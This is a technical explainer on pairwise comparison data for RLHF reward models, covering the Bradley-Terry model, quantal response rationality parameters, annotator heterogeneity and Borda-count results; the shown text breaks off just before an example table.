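# Separating annotator noise from stable preference differences in pairwise comparison data

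## What a pairwise comparison records

A pairwise comparison is a person's choice between two items. Psychologists have built theories of such choices since the 1920s. Developers of AI language models now use them to learn what people want from a model's responses. An annotator, someone the developer pays or asks to judge, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a program that estimates how much people want a given response and outputs that estimate as a single number, the reward. The developer then adjusts the language model towards responses with higher rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

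Annotators often disagree. Some of the disagreement is noise, as when an annotator misreads a sentence, or sees little difference between the two responses and might have picked the other one an hour later. Some of it reflects lasting differences in what people want, such as a preference for short answers over long ones. A developer who could distinguish the two would treat them differently, but a single recorded choice looks the same in both cases, and most training data consist of single recorded choices.

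### How developers collect comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's conversations with many language models. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a warning to check recent sources. The participant preferred the Ramaphosa answer, and the comparison consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. It would be identical whether the participant cared about accuracy, the warning or the fuller sentence.

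Annotation interfaces vary more than the data they produce. Lambert (2025), a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Anthropic's team reduced the eight levels to a win or loss before training. Because annotators couldn't record a tie on that scale, the dataset shows a preference even when they saw no difference between the responses.

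*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the team broke each ranking into pairs, producing between 6 and 36 comparisons. Comparisons taken from one ranking are always consistent with each other, so they don't show whether the same contractor would have ranked the responses the same way a day later. Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, roughly the rate to expect if 84% of them preferred the same response in every pair. A separate group, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed slightly more often, 77.3% of the time.

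Measuring agreement requires two people to judge the same pair, which is uncommon. Most InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor because of cost, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that extra labels could have shown where a single model was unlikely to suit everyone. OpenAI's earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), drew 10 to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool, but most other comparisons went to one person. One label per pair is now so common that *ResponseRank* (2025), which had four labels for every pair, used one at random to imitate typical data collection. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two labels per pair and could keep only a small subset of one of its source datasets.

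Often the annotator's identity is missing too. About 115 people produced Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, according to *MixDPO* (2026), but the release doesn't record who made each choice. PRISM has plenty of information about its participants, but it assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out. MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs, is one of the few public collections with several labels per pair and a record of who gave them. The major commercial developers virtually stopped reporting on their annotators' backgrounds after 2022, according to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

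Comparisons with no record of which choices came from the same person are anonymous data. Linked data keep that record.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into rewards, developers mostly use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a reward r, and an annotator picks A over B with probability

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

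Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a gap of 0.85 gives 0.7, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Training works backwards from the choices to the rewards. The developer takes a language model, swaps its last layer for one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the whole thing until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

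−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If 70 of 100 annotators choose A over B, the average loss on the pair is −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d), where d is the reward gap r(A) − r(B). This loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At that point, the reward gap equals the logarithm of the odds that people choose A. The loss there is 0.61, and further training on this pair cannot lower it.

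Reward model training data almost never includes a hundred votes on the same pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this data with Chatbot Arena, a public contest where people had compared 130 language models 1.7 million times, an average of more than 26,000 matches per model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in one comparison. A predicted probability of 0.7 for a pair is therefore an extrapolation from annotators' choices between other, similar responses.

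The Bradley-Terry formula also links the results on different pairs. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the reward gaps add, so A has to beat C about 84% of the time. Real choices may not follow that pattern. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) therefore starts from the "conditional preference distribution", which gives the probability that each response wins for every prompt and every pair. Comparison data define this distribution however they were produced, but Bradley-Terry can represent only some such distributions. A single pair can't violate the pattern, because any split that isn't unanimous corresponds to some reward gap.

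### Where the formula comes from

Bradley-Terry can be derived from what economists call a random utility model. Each time an annotator compares two responses, each response's reward is combined with a random error, giving r(A) + ε_A and r(B) + ε_B, and the annotator chooses the response with the larger total. The annotator therefore chooses A when ε_B < ε_A + d, where d = r(A) − r(B).

Everything now depends on how the errors behave. Let them be independent, each with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve on which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^−x). If ε_A happens to equal x, the chance that ε_B falls below x + d is exp(−e^−(x+d)). Averaging over all the values x can take gives

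P(A beats B) = ∫ e^−x · exp(−e^−x) · exp(−e^−(x+d)) dx.

Substituting t = e^−x turns the integral into ∫ exp(−t(1 + e^−d)) dt from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^−d), or σ(d), the Bradley-Terry probability. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone had assumed normally distributed errors, which give a slightly different S-curve. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic version to better fit and mathematical convenience, so the curve's exact shape is little evidence about psychology.

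The choice probability depends only on d, the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons can show how far A is ahead of B but not whether both are excellent or both are dreadful. OpenAI's team set the zero point by convention, shifting InstructGPT's rewards so that the answers its contractors had written averaged zero.

Statisticians have a word for this. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind at hand would fix its value uniquely. It is not identifiable if two different values would give every possible dataset the same probability. Under Bradley-Terry the gap r(A) − r(B) is identifiable and r(A) on its own is not, or as Liu and colleagues put it, only relative rewards are. This is a different problem from having too little data. A small sample leaves an identifiable quantity uncertain, and a bigger sample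 helps. With an unidentifiable quantity a bigger sample of the same kind does nothing. (The size of the errors raises a similar problem, since doubling both the errors and the gap changes no choice; quantal response models handle it with a separate parameter, λ, for how sharply people respond to reward.)

### Two readings of 0.7

The derivation does not specify where the errors come from. A 0.7 probability of choosing A may describe one person who would pick A seven times out of ten, or a population in which 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B, and chance only determines who answers.

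Thurstone modelled a person whose values for the options vary randomly from one choice to the next. R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) instead sets a rule for the choice probabilities without modelling errors. The rule is that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. It follows that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to a positive score. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model with e^r as the score. Daniel McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (circulated in 1972, published in 1974) connected Luce's formula to a population in which each person maximises their own utility. According to his later account, independent and identically distributed errors lead to Luce's formula only if they follow a Gumbel distribution.

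In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) compared two cases. In one, a single subject draws a new utility function at every choice. In the other, an experimenter draws people at random from a population with fixed but differing utilities and offers each person one choice. He called the two cases "formally equivalent". The equivalence depends on each person choosing only once on a given pair, which is almost exactly the case in RLHF data.

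Work on reward models uses both readings. Sun and colleagues treat the population reading as standard. In this reading, an annotator is picked at random, and a true reward plus a personal bias fully determines that annotator's choice. They add that placing the randomness in the choice instead gives the same model. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) combine the two readings in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. In their model, each annotator has a private set of rewards and also makes Gumbel errors, and the pooled probability is the average over annotators.

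The population reading needs a stronger assumption than it seems to. Its derivation requires a person's error on one response to be independent of their error on the next, and tastes are rarely independent in this way. In McFadden's illustration, people split evenly between a bicycle and a pony. If a second bicycle in another colour is added, Luce's formula gives each option a third. But the people who wanted a pony still want one, so the sensible forecast is a half for the pony and a quarter for each bicycle. Similarly, an annotator who dislikes long answers will tend to dislike all of them. Lasting tastes can therefore show up across many different choices even though they don't show up in a single pair.

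### Seventy votes to thirty

Suppose 100 annotators, drawn at random from a large population, each judge the same pair once. Seventy choose A and thirty choose B. Three different populations could produce this result.

| World | What people do | Expected votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| Wavering | Everyone chooses A with probability 0.7, each time they judge | 100 × 0.7 = 70 |
| Split | 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B | 70 |
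| Indifferent | 40% always choose A; 60% have no preference and flip a coin | 40 + 60 × 0.5 = 70 |

A reward model trained on unlimited votes from any of these worlds learns the same gap of 0.85 in favour of A, but what the developer should do next depends on the world. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes three actions: denoise, personalise or query.

If everyone leans towards A and votes for B come from mistakes or passing moods, the developer should average the votes, because a language model that produces A suits the whole population.

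When the split comes from stable preferences, averaging gives 30% of people a response they would reject every time. Their votes accurately reflect what they want. If the product allows it, the developer should give different people different responses. Otherwise, someone has to decide whose wishes prevail, and collecting more votes will not settle that. Saravanan and colleagues do not claim that every lasting disagreement is worth honouring.

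In the indifferent world, nobody prefers B, and all thirty of its votes came from people who chose at random. A developer who tried to personalise would look for a group of B-lovers that does not exist. One who averaged would pick the right winner but mistake a mostly indifferent population for one with a moderate shared preference. The sensible course is to ask again with a clearer question or a "no preference" option.

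Nobody can tell from the votes which world produced them, because any sequence of votes is equally likely in all three. In each world, every vote is an independent draw that comes up A with probability 0.7. Saravanan and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the vote is unanimous, anonymous forced choices identify the average vote and nothing more about the disagreement behind it. They score A as +1 and B as −1, so a 70/30 split averages 0.40. At that average, the share of judgments with no preference behind them could be anything from zero to 60%. Persistent disagreement, written τ, is the variance between people in their average choice. It could be anything from zero to 0.84 if everyone has a preference, and up to 0.24 if 60% have none. The wavering world has a τ of 0, the split world 0.84 and the indifferent world 0.24, with a continuous range of mixtures between them. Any test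 that has to pick between two such worlds from anonymous votes alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

This result assumes that people with no preference are equally likely to choose either response. If they tended to click the response on the left, the average would mix preference with habit. A tally of 70 to 30 also does not record how much of the split would persist if the same people were asked again, or how many of them were guessing. Repeating the question would measure the first, and adding a "no preference" button would measure the second.

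## The rationality parameter in quantal response models

The Bradley-Terry formula treats every annotator as equally careful. Faced with a reward gap of 1, someone who reads every line and someone who skims both pick the better response 73% of the time. Quantal response models drop that restriction. They keep a reward r for each response and multiply the reward gap by a rationality parameter, λ, which belongs to the person choosing:

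P(A beats B) = σ(λ(r(A) − r(B))).

At λ = 0 the gap has no effect, and the person chooses at random. As λ grows without limit, the probability of picking the better response approaches 100%, however small the gap. At λ = 1 the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. For a gap of 1, a λ of 0.5 gives the better response a 62% chance and a λ of 3.5 gives it 97%. Papers on reward learning often write β instead of λ and call the rule Boltzmann rationality.

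In the random utility derivation, multiplying both errors by a scale μ gives the formula above with λ = 1/μ, so a low λ means large errors relative to the rewards.

Under this rule, people make large mistakes less often than small ones. A person with λ = 1 picks the worse response 27% of the time when the gap is 1 and 5% of the time when it is 3. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, trace the idea to psychologists' experiments on perception. People asked which of two lights is brighter are rarely wrong when the difference is large, but are close to guessing when it is tiny. Some economists have instead modelled mistakes as "trembles", which are equally likely however much worse the chosen option is. No value of λ is a good fit for an annotator who hits the wrong button one time in twenty on easy and hard pairs alike.

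"Rationality" is an imprecise name for λ. Goeree and colleagues point out that the errors can represent misperception, but also differences in risk aversion, envy or altruism that the payoffs leave out. In annotation, the errors also include any taste that the common reward omits. A low λ therefore shows that the reward explains little of what a person chose, which may or may not be due to carelessness.

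### From games to annotation

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought quantal response into game theory in 1995. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution of a game, each player makes the best possible reply to what the others do. In McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, each player replies noisily and allows for the noise in everyone else's replies. Each player's choice probabilities depend on the expected payoffs of their options, which depend on the other players' choice probabilities. In equilibrium, all the players' choice probabilities are consistent with one another.

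This feedback can change behaviour a lot. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each name a number, and both receive the lower of the two, with a bonus for whoever named it. In the Nash equilibrium, both name the lowest number allowed, whatever the size of the bonus. Real players name higher numbers when the bonus is small. Quantal response equilibrium reproduces this pattern because, with a small bonus, a player loses little by naming the higher number, and each player knows that the other will sometimes do so.

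Annotators don't normally play a game. Someone whose pay is the same whatever other annotators choose has no reason to guess what they will do. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, treats this as the special case in which payoffs don't depend on the rest of the population. The equilibrium drops out, leaving only the response rule. (A developer who paid a bonus for agreeing with the majority would bring the equilibrium back, since annotators would then have to predict one another.)

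### Players who differ in skill

The usual version of quantal response equilibrium gives every player the same λ. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber relaxed this in 2000, using two-player games with two options each, different payoffs for the two roles and no pure-strategy equilibrium. They found little sign of the change in behaviour that the logit formula predicts when payoffs increase, but a model in which λ varied between players fitted the choices significantly better than one with a common λ.

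In *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) describe a quantal response equilibrium in which each player draws a λ, which they call "skill", from a distribution that everyone knows, though nobody knows anyone else's draw. They also tried a version in which players wrongly believe that the others are less skilled than they are.

They tested both on 74 undergraduates at Caltech and UCLA in April 2004. Each student played 17 different matrix games once, against randomly matched opponents, and 25 rounds of a betting game. The table gives each model's negative log-likelihood on the 1,210 choices from the matrix games, where lower values mean a better fit.

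| Model | Fitted separately to each game | One fit for all 17 games |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 1,329.0 | 1,329.0 |
| One λ for everyone | 1,134.1 | 1,192.0 |
| λ varies, and players know how it varies | 1,132.3 | 1,183.0 |
| λ varies, and players think others less skilled | 1,093.0 | 1,164.4 |

Letting λ vary barely improved the fit within single games, and Rogers and colleagues could not reject a common λ in any of the 17. They could reject it when they fitted all the games together (p < 0.001), but the fit improved by less than 1%. Allowing for mistaken beliefs about other players improved the fit more, but such beliefs don't apply to an annotator who isn't playing against anyone. In the betting game, where two players with different private information could agree to a bet that one of them had to lose, the best-fitting spread of λ was zero.

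Two details weaken the case for λ as a lasting personal trait. The researchers fitted the models to the total number of choices of each option, not to each student's record, so a spread in λ reflects the group's overall pattern of choices and doesn't show that the same students were precise in game after game. The common λ also varied across the 17 games, although the same students were playing. Its finite estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.98, and in two games the best fit was infinite.

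Whatever its size, this variation in λ reflects differences in skill, because the experimenters set the payoffs in money and the model assumes that every player wants more money. Economists call differences in λ "scale heterogeneity" and differences in what people want "taste heterogeneity".

If annotators share a reward function in which A is better, every annotator with a positive λ chooses A more than half the time, whether λ is 3.5 or 0.5. Anyone could check this prediction with enough data. In the previous section's example, where 30% of people always choose B, a model with shared rewards and varying λ can only treat those votes as mistakes.

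### Why one λ understates the average

Most applications fit a single λ to everybody. Golman proved that when people's λ values differ, this fitted value is lower than their average.

Take m people with rationality parameters λ₁ to λ_m who share a reward gap Δ > 0 between A and B. The share of choices that go to A is the average of σ(λ_iΔ). An analyst who assumes a common λ picks the value that reproduces this share, which means solving

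σ(λ_fit Δ) = (1/m) Σ σ(λ_iΔ).

To the right of zero the logistic curve is concave, meaning that it rises ever more slowly. On a concave curve, the average height of several points is never more than the height of the curve at their average position. This is Jensen's inequality, and here it gives

(1/m) Σ σ(λ_iΔ) ≤ σ(λ̄Δ),

where λ̄ is the average of the λ_i. Combining the two lines gives σ(λ_fit Δ) ≤ σ(λ̄Δ). Since σ always increases, λ_fit ≤ λ̄, with equality only if everyone has the same λ. The argument works in mirror image if B is better. It also holds for any error distribution with a single peak, because each of these gives a response curve of the same general shape.

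Suppose half the population has λ = 0.5 and half has λ = 3.5, for an average of 2. With a reward gap of 2, the first half choose A with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and the second half with probability σ(7) = 0.999, so 86.5% of choices go to A. The single λ that gives 86.5% at this gap is log(0.865/0.135)/2, or about 0.93, which is less than half the average. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps.

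| Reward gap | λ = 0.5 chooses A | λ = 3.5 chooses A | Overall | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52.5% | 66.8% | 59.7% | 1.96 |
| 1 | 62.2% | 97.1% | 79.7% | 1.37 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 99.9% | 86.5% | 0.93 |
| 5 | 92.4% | over 99.9% | 96.2% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.57 |

The bias arises because careful people have little room to improve. At a gap of 2, the half with λ = 3.5 is already right 999 times in a thousand, so raising their λ to 35 would barely change the data. The other half makes 99.7% of the mistakes, so the fitted λ depends mostly on them. The bias disappears at tiny gaps because the logistic curve is nearly a straight line there, and averaging straight lines gives a line with the average slope. Golman shows that at very large gaps the fitted λ tends to the lowest λ in the population.

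A common λ estimated in one setting can be a poor guide to another, even if no individual's λ changes. In a 1972 experiment by Guyer and Rapoport, 214 people played a game where one option always paid one unit more than the other. They chose it 90% of the time, which gives a common λ of log 9, or about 2.2. If half the players were careful and half careless, the careless half could have a λ as low as 1.39 and the careful half could have almost any λ above 2.2. One mixture that fits the data combines 1.39 with 461. If that population played the same game with payoffs a hundred times smaller, the fitted common λ would be about 108.

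The same thing happens in a reward model. A Bradley-Terry model fixes λ at 1, so it absorbs the population's λ into the rewards. Trained on unlimited votes from the mixed population above, it would learn gaps of 0.39, 1.86 and 5.70 where the true gaps are 0.2, 2 and 10. The largest true gap is fifty times the smallest, but the largest learned gap is only about fifteen times the smallest.

Golman (2011), in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, makes the general point that a population of people who each follow the logit rule doesn't follow it as a group. Suppose a mixed population compares three responses, where A's reward is 2 higher than B's and B's is 2 higher than C's. If the population prefers A to B and B to C 86.5% of the time each, Bradley-Terry predicts that it will prefer A to C 97.6% of the time, but it would do so only 94% of the time. Training can't fix this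 by adjusting the three rewards, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps.

Pooling at least preserves the order of the responses when everyone has a positive λ and the same rewards, because each person is then more likely to choose the better response, and so is the group. Variation in skill still distorts the distances between responses.

### What quantal response can rule out

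These results depend on the shape of the errors, which the data don't guarantee. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2003), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, objected that without restrictions on the errors, quantal response can reproduce any pattern of choices in a single game. A good fit would then be no evidence that people choose this way.

Goeree and colleagues show how this works with two simple constructions for one person choosing between two options. Suppose B pays 2 and A pays 1, and we want a model in which the person chooses A, the worse option, 90% of the time. In the simpler construction, B's error is always zero. A's error is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so it averages zero. A therefore seems to be worth 3 in 90% of cases, and the person chooses it over B, which always seems to be worth 2.

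Requiring both errors to have the same distribution doesn't help if they can depend on each other. Suppose B's error is uniformly distributed between 0 and 20, and A's error is B's plus 2, minus 20 if the sum exceeds 20. Both errors then have the same distribution, but A's is higher by 2 in nine cases out of ten, so the person again chooses the worse option 90% of the time.

The reply from Goeree and colleagues is to put the restrictions on the choices directly. They call a quantal response regular if it satisfies four conditions:

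- every option has some chance of being chosen (interiority);
- choice probabilities change without jumps as payoffs change (continuity);
- raising an option's payoff raises its chance (responsiveness);
- options with higher payoffs have higher chances (monotonicity).

Both constructions above violate monotonicity, so a regular model rules them out. Models with errors that are independent and identically distributed across the options, such as the logit model, satisfy all four conditions under mild assumptions. Golman proves that if everyone in a population has a regular quantal response, the population as a whole does too. A game theorist who doesn't know how λ varies can still predict that most people won't choose the option that pays less, and can test that prediction.

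This defence works better in a laboratory than in annotation. An experimenter sets the payoffs, say 2 for B and 1 for A, whereas a developer infers the rewards from the votes, so monotonicity holds automatically on any single pair.

The conditions constrain the data again when the same rewards must explain choices on many overlapping pairs. If annotators differ only in λ, those rewards must also explain each individual's choices, so no one should reliably choose against the majority on any pair. To check that, a developer needs data that links choices to individual annotators.

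### λ in reward modelling

People who collected judgments from crowds needed a way to discount unreliable workers well before chatbots. Crowd-BT, a method that Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, ranks items from crowdsourced comparisons and scores the workers at the same time. It gives each worker k a reliability η_k, the chance that the worker reports the underlying comparison the right way round:

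P_k(A beats B) = η_k σ(d) + (1 − η_k) σ(−d),

where d is the gap r(A) − r(B). A worker with η = 1 follows Bradley-Terry, one with η = 0.5 guesses, and one with η below 0.5 tends to report the opposite of the consensus.

Reliability here works like a tremble, so a worker with η = 0.9 gets about 10% of comparisons wrong even when one item is vastly better. Under quantal response, those mistakes would disappear. The reliability parameter η better describes annotators who click without reading, while the quantal response parameter λ better describes those who read but can't see fine differences.

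Several later methods give each annotator a separate λ. Liu, Shi and Sun survey these methods from 2020 onwards and note that they are limited because one number per person has to cover every kind of prompt. A nurse might judge medical answers well but guess about tax law. More recent models therefore let λ vary with the type of prompt or with facts about the annotator.

Many systems don't estimate λ and simply set it to 1 or another convenient constant. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested how this affects reward learning, using simulated people who gave feedback to a robot in small grid worlds. To calibrate λ, the researchers had each simulated person answer five questions on each of four known reward functions, then found the λ that best explained the answers. They then used that λ to infer an unknown reward.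 When the simulated people were very noisy, the estimated λ worked much better than λ = 1, and nearly as well as the true value.

Overestimating λ damaged the inferred rewards much more than underestimating it did. To see why, suppose someone picks a response whose true reward is lower by 2. If the analyst assumes λ = 0.5, the true rewards give that choice a 27% chance, so it is only weak evidence against them. At λ = 3.5, the chance is about one in a thousand, so the analyst will look for other rewards that make the mistake a sensible choice. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the true reward's likelihood falls exponentially with the assumed λ whenever the person makes a mistake. They advise anyone who can't estimate λ well to err on the low side.

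Golman's bias can be harmful even though it lowers the fitted λ, because the fitted value falls below the population average but can remain above the λ of careless annotators. In the mixed population above, the fitted λ at a gap of 2 is 0.93, nearly twice the careless half's true λ of 0.5. The analyst therefore trusts the careful half too little and the careless half too much, and the second error is the damaging one.

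Calibration requires questions whose right answers the researchers already know. Nobody has these for open-ended writing, so a developer has to estimate rewards and λ together. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) does this with one reward function for all annotators and a λ that depends on each annotator's background. The λ is a weighted sum of traits such as age, education and experience with language models. The reward is a weighted sum of 2,048 features that a small pretrained language model computes from the prompt and response.

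Because the formula multiplies the two sets of weights together, the loss isn't convex in both at once, and training could get stuck in a false minimum. The loss is convex in either set when the other is held fixed, so the training procedure alternates, adjusting the reward weights a little, then the λ weights, and so on. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that this converges if it starts close enough to the right answer. They also set the weight on one background trait to 1, because the multiplication means that comparisons don't determine the overall scale of λ.

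They applied the method to PRISM, which has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They kept the first turn of each conversation and turned people's scores for competing responses into 42,306 comparisons. The estimated λ rose with age. Compared with a baseline group, it was 0.19 higher for people aged 35 to 44 and 0.28 higher for those aged 55 to 64. It was 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.08 lower for people unsure whether they had used one directly. It was only 0.01 higher for fluent English speakers.

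Liu, Lu and Sun interpret a higher λ as more reliable judgment. That is plausible for familiarity with language models, but less obvious for living in the United States, which adds 0.16, or never having married, which adds 0.13. Because the model assumes everyone shares one reward function, λ also rises with how closely a group's tastes match the pooled reward, so a group with consistent but different preferences will look careless.

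The intervals around these estimates are also too narrow because they assume that all the comparisons are independent, when many come from one person scoring several responses to the same prompt. The interval for the oldest group listed, for example, runs from 0.277 to 0.289. λ also depends only on background, so a careful annotator and a careless one with the same background get the same value.

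The language-model experiments don't settle whether varying λ gives better rewards. Liu, Lu and Sun used the fitted model to choose the best of between 20 and 128 responses to a prompt, either by the highest estimated reward or by the highest lower end of a confidence interval. A separate reward model usually scored the second rule's choices higher, for example 299.8 against 294.7 with 40 candidates. This is evidence for taking uncertainty into account, but both rules used the same fitted rewards. Testing λ would require a comparison with a model that gives everyone the same λ.

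Developers can also use estimates of λ to decide whom to ask. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that choose the annotator and the comparison together, so that each answer provides as much information as possible about the reward. Under quantal response, the information one choice provides about a gap d is λ²p(1 − p), where p = σ(λd). When two responses are almost equally good, p is close to 0.5, and an annotator with λ = 3.5 provides about 49 times as much information as one with λ = 0.5.

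At a gap of 2 the ranking reverses. The careful annotator picks A almost every time, which shows that A is better but little about how much better. The careless one picks A 73% of the time, and that rate changes with the size of the gap, so each of their answers gives over four times as much information about it. Careful annotators are the better choice if a developer needs only the order of two responses, but a developer who needs the size of the gap can learn from occasional mistakes, provided they really are mistakes and the developer knows how often the annotator makes them.

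## What a single reward model learns from people who disagree

When annotators share one reward function and differ only in λ, pooling their choices distorts the reward differences between responses but keeps the responses in the right order. Pooling people who want different things can change the order too, and can produce choice probabilities that no set of rewards fits, however much data a developer collects.

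### Choices that no single reward fits

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove this with a small example. Two equally large groups judge responses A, B and C. One group's rewards are 1, 2 and 3, and the other's are 1, 2 and 4. Everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model. Across the whole population, B beats A 73.1% of the time, C beats B 80.6% and C beats A 91.7%. A single Bradley-Terry model that matched the first two figures would predict 91.9% for the last. The error is small because the groups nearly agree, but more data of the same kind won't remove it. Statisticians call such a model misspecified because it can't represent the true probabilities.

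The proof uses a test that works on any three responses, A, B and C. Suppose a different person judges each pair. Under Bradley-Terry, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equals the chance that all three results are reversed, because multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives the same numerator, e^(r(A)+r(B)+r(C)), and the same denominator in both cases. In the mixed population, the two chances are 4.8% and 4.9%.

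Sharper disagreement makes the failure much worse. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the Condorcet cycle, a classic case from voting theory. A third of the population ranks the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. As Dong and colleagues point out, a two-thirds majority requires a reward gap of log 2, so the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 3 log 2, but for any choice of rewards they add up to zero.

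By symmetry, the best Bradley-Terry fit here gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted the true percentages. A developer who saw only the rewards might conclude that people don't care which response they get, even though each person has firm preferences.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* gives the exact condition under which a single reward model can fit comparison data. Each response must have a positive score h such that the odds of y beating z equal h(y)/h(z) for every pair compared in the data. One way to guarantee this is to draw the winning and losing responses independently, for example from a generator of good answers and a generator of bad ones. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency as a winner and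 its frequency as a loser. Developers can arrange this when they construct the comparisons themselves, but nothing guarantees that the condition holds when people with different tastes make the comparisons.

When the condition fails, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the real ones. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, the extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The result therefore depends on both what people want and which pairs the developer collected.

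A bigger model doesn't necessarily reduce the excess loss. Dong and colleagues split this loss into two parts, one from treating different responses as identical and one from forcing inconsistent pooled choices onto a single scale. A more detailed representation of the responses shrinks the first part but can enlarge the second by exposing more cycles in the pooled choices. In their experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbots, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

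### Why the fit ranks by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training on pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count, even when the model is misspecified. A response's Borda count, a term from voting theory, is its average chance of winning against the alternatives it is compared with. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace the equation behind the result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

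Take one prompt, allow every response its own freely adjustable reward, and assume unlimited comparisons. Let D be the distribution that supplies the responses. The loss is

L = −E[P(y beats z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))],

averaged over y and z drawn from D. Its derivative with respect to the reward of one response y is

D(y) · E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)].

At the minimum this is zero, so

E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E_z[P(y beats z)].

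The left-hand side is the average win rate the model predicts for y, and the right-hand side is y's Borda count. The trained model therefore gets each response's average win rate right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

Define f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))], the predicted average win rate of a response with reward t. Raising t raises every term in the average, so f is strictly increasing, and it is the same function for every response. By the equation above, y's Borda count is f(r(y)), so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

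This argument does not depend on why people chose as they did, because a random vote counts toward P(y beats z) in the same way as one cast from conviction.

Siththaranjan and colleagues assumed that every pair is equally likely to be compared. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to unequal sampling and to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. But the proof requires that each response's reward can be adjusted independently, which isn't true of real reward models because they score every response with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Luise Ge and others for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. For some populations, a trained model of this kind ranks a response below one that every annotator likes less, which Borda count never does.

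### Borda count and average reward

A developer serving many people with one model might prefer the response with the highest average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot. Information about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college, matters a great deal to a minority of users and is a slight nuisance to the better-off majority. Including it gives the higher average reward, but most votes go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

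They also show that Borda count doesn't capture how strongly people feel if each person always picks the response they value more. A response's Borda count is then its average percentile in people's personal rankings, and a person's top response gets the same percentile whether they slightly prefer it or desperately need it.

Borda count and average reward rank responses in the same order when each person's departures from the average reward are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. The shape of the errors must also meet a technical requirement. Momentary misjudgments might be independent and identically distributed in this way, but lasting tastes rarely are. Pooling is therefore fairly safe when the disagreement is noise and riskier when it is taste.

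Shirali and colleagues analyze an example about summaries. Three groups of equal size have the rewards below, and everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with λ = 1.
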